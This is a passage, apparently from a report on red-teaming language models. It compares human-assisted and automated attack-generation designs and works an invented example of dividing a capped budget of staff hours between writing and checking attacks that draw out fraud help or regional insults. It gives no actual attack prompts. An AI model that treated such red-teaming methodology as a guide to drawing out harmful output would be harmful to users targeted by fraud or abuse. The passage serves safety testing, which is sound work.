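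| Suggestions for students | Yes | No | Equal time for students, with the models' cost extra |
| Persona tool | Yes, always in the same order | Not with practitioners involved | No |
| ARES | Yes | No | Similar time for experts, with the models' cost extra |
| Constitutional Classifiers | No | No | No |

None of these designs has been compared with both people alone and models alone at equal cost. For some, the missing comparison would be easy to add. Park and colleagues could send their model's suggestions to the shopping assistant without students, then have experts judge all the answers without knowing their source. If the unaided model succeeded as often as the assisted students, the students would have contributed little to the success rate, though they might still have noticed failures outside the eight listed types.

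WildTeaming looks very cheap because its tactics came from unpaid users. A company that had to pay people to invent 5,688 tactics would spend much more, and anyone comparing WildTeaming fairly with hired red-teamers should at least mention that cost.

### Where the next human hour should go

Without such studies, a team can still keep records and decide where its people are most useful. In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to test whether a chatbot will help with fraud or produce insults aimed at people from a particular region. Its staff can write attacks or check the results of model-written attacks, which takes one hour per thousand prompts. To protect the staff, the company limits their total exposure to 20 hours.

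| | Fraud | Regional insults |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of failure per hour of human writing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New kinds of failure per thousand model prompts | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Checking the model's results counts toward people's exposure limit, just as writing attacks does. The first hour should go to checking the model's fraud attacks, because that yields 1.2 new kinds of failure, compared with 0.8 for the best kind of writing. If no checking were needed, the company could run the model on both subjects and spend every human hour writing regional insults, where people find the most.

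Discoveries become rarer as the work goes on, so it would be a mistake to spend all 20 hours that way. Suppose that with every five hours of work, the yield from checking fraud attacks halves and the yield from writing regional insults falls by a quarter.

| Hours already spent on the task | Checking fraud attacks, new kinds per hour | Writing regional insults, new kinds per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
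| 5 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 15 to 20 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

After five hours of checking, the company should spend the next hour writing regional insults, because 0.8 is now more than 0.6. If it keeps choosing this way, it will spend ten hours on each task and find 16 kinds of failure, compared with about 11 if it spent all 20 hours on either one.

The answer changes if some failures are worse than others. Suppose the company decides that a new kind of regional insult matters three times as much as a new kind of fraud. The first hour of writing insults is then worth 2.4 points (3 × 0.8), twice as much as an hour of checking fraud, so it should come first. The best plan is then 15 hours of writing and five of checking, which scores 33.75 points, compared with 30 for the even split. Insults should get the first hour at any weight above 1.5, so the company doesn't need an exact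 weight to decide where to start.

The company should also consider how hard the work is on its staff. If writing insults is unpleasant enough that each hour should count as two towards the limit, its value falls to 1.2 points per hour of permitted exposure, the same as checking fraud. A company that weights severity for users but not for workers would assign its staff to the most distressing task. The limit should apply to each person separately, since otherwise the one employee from the region might do all the writing.

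In practice the rates would be uncertain. Someone who finds four new kinds of failure in five hours has an apparent rate of 0.8 per hour, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2. A team should therefore try each task for a few hours before committing to a plan, and update the figures as it goes. It should also leave some hours unassigned, because a table with two subjects leaves out the value of finding a third.
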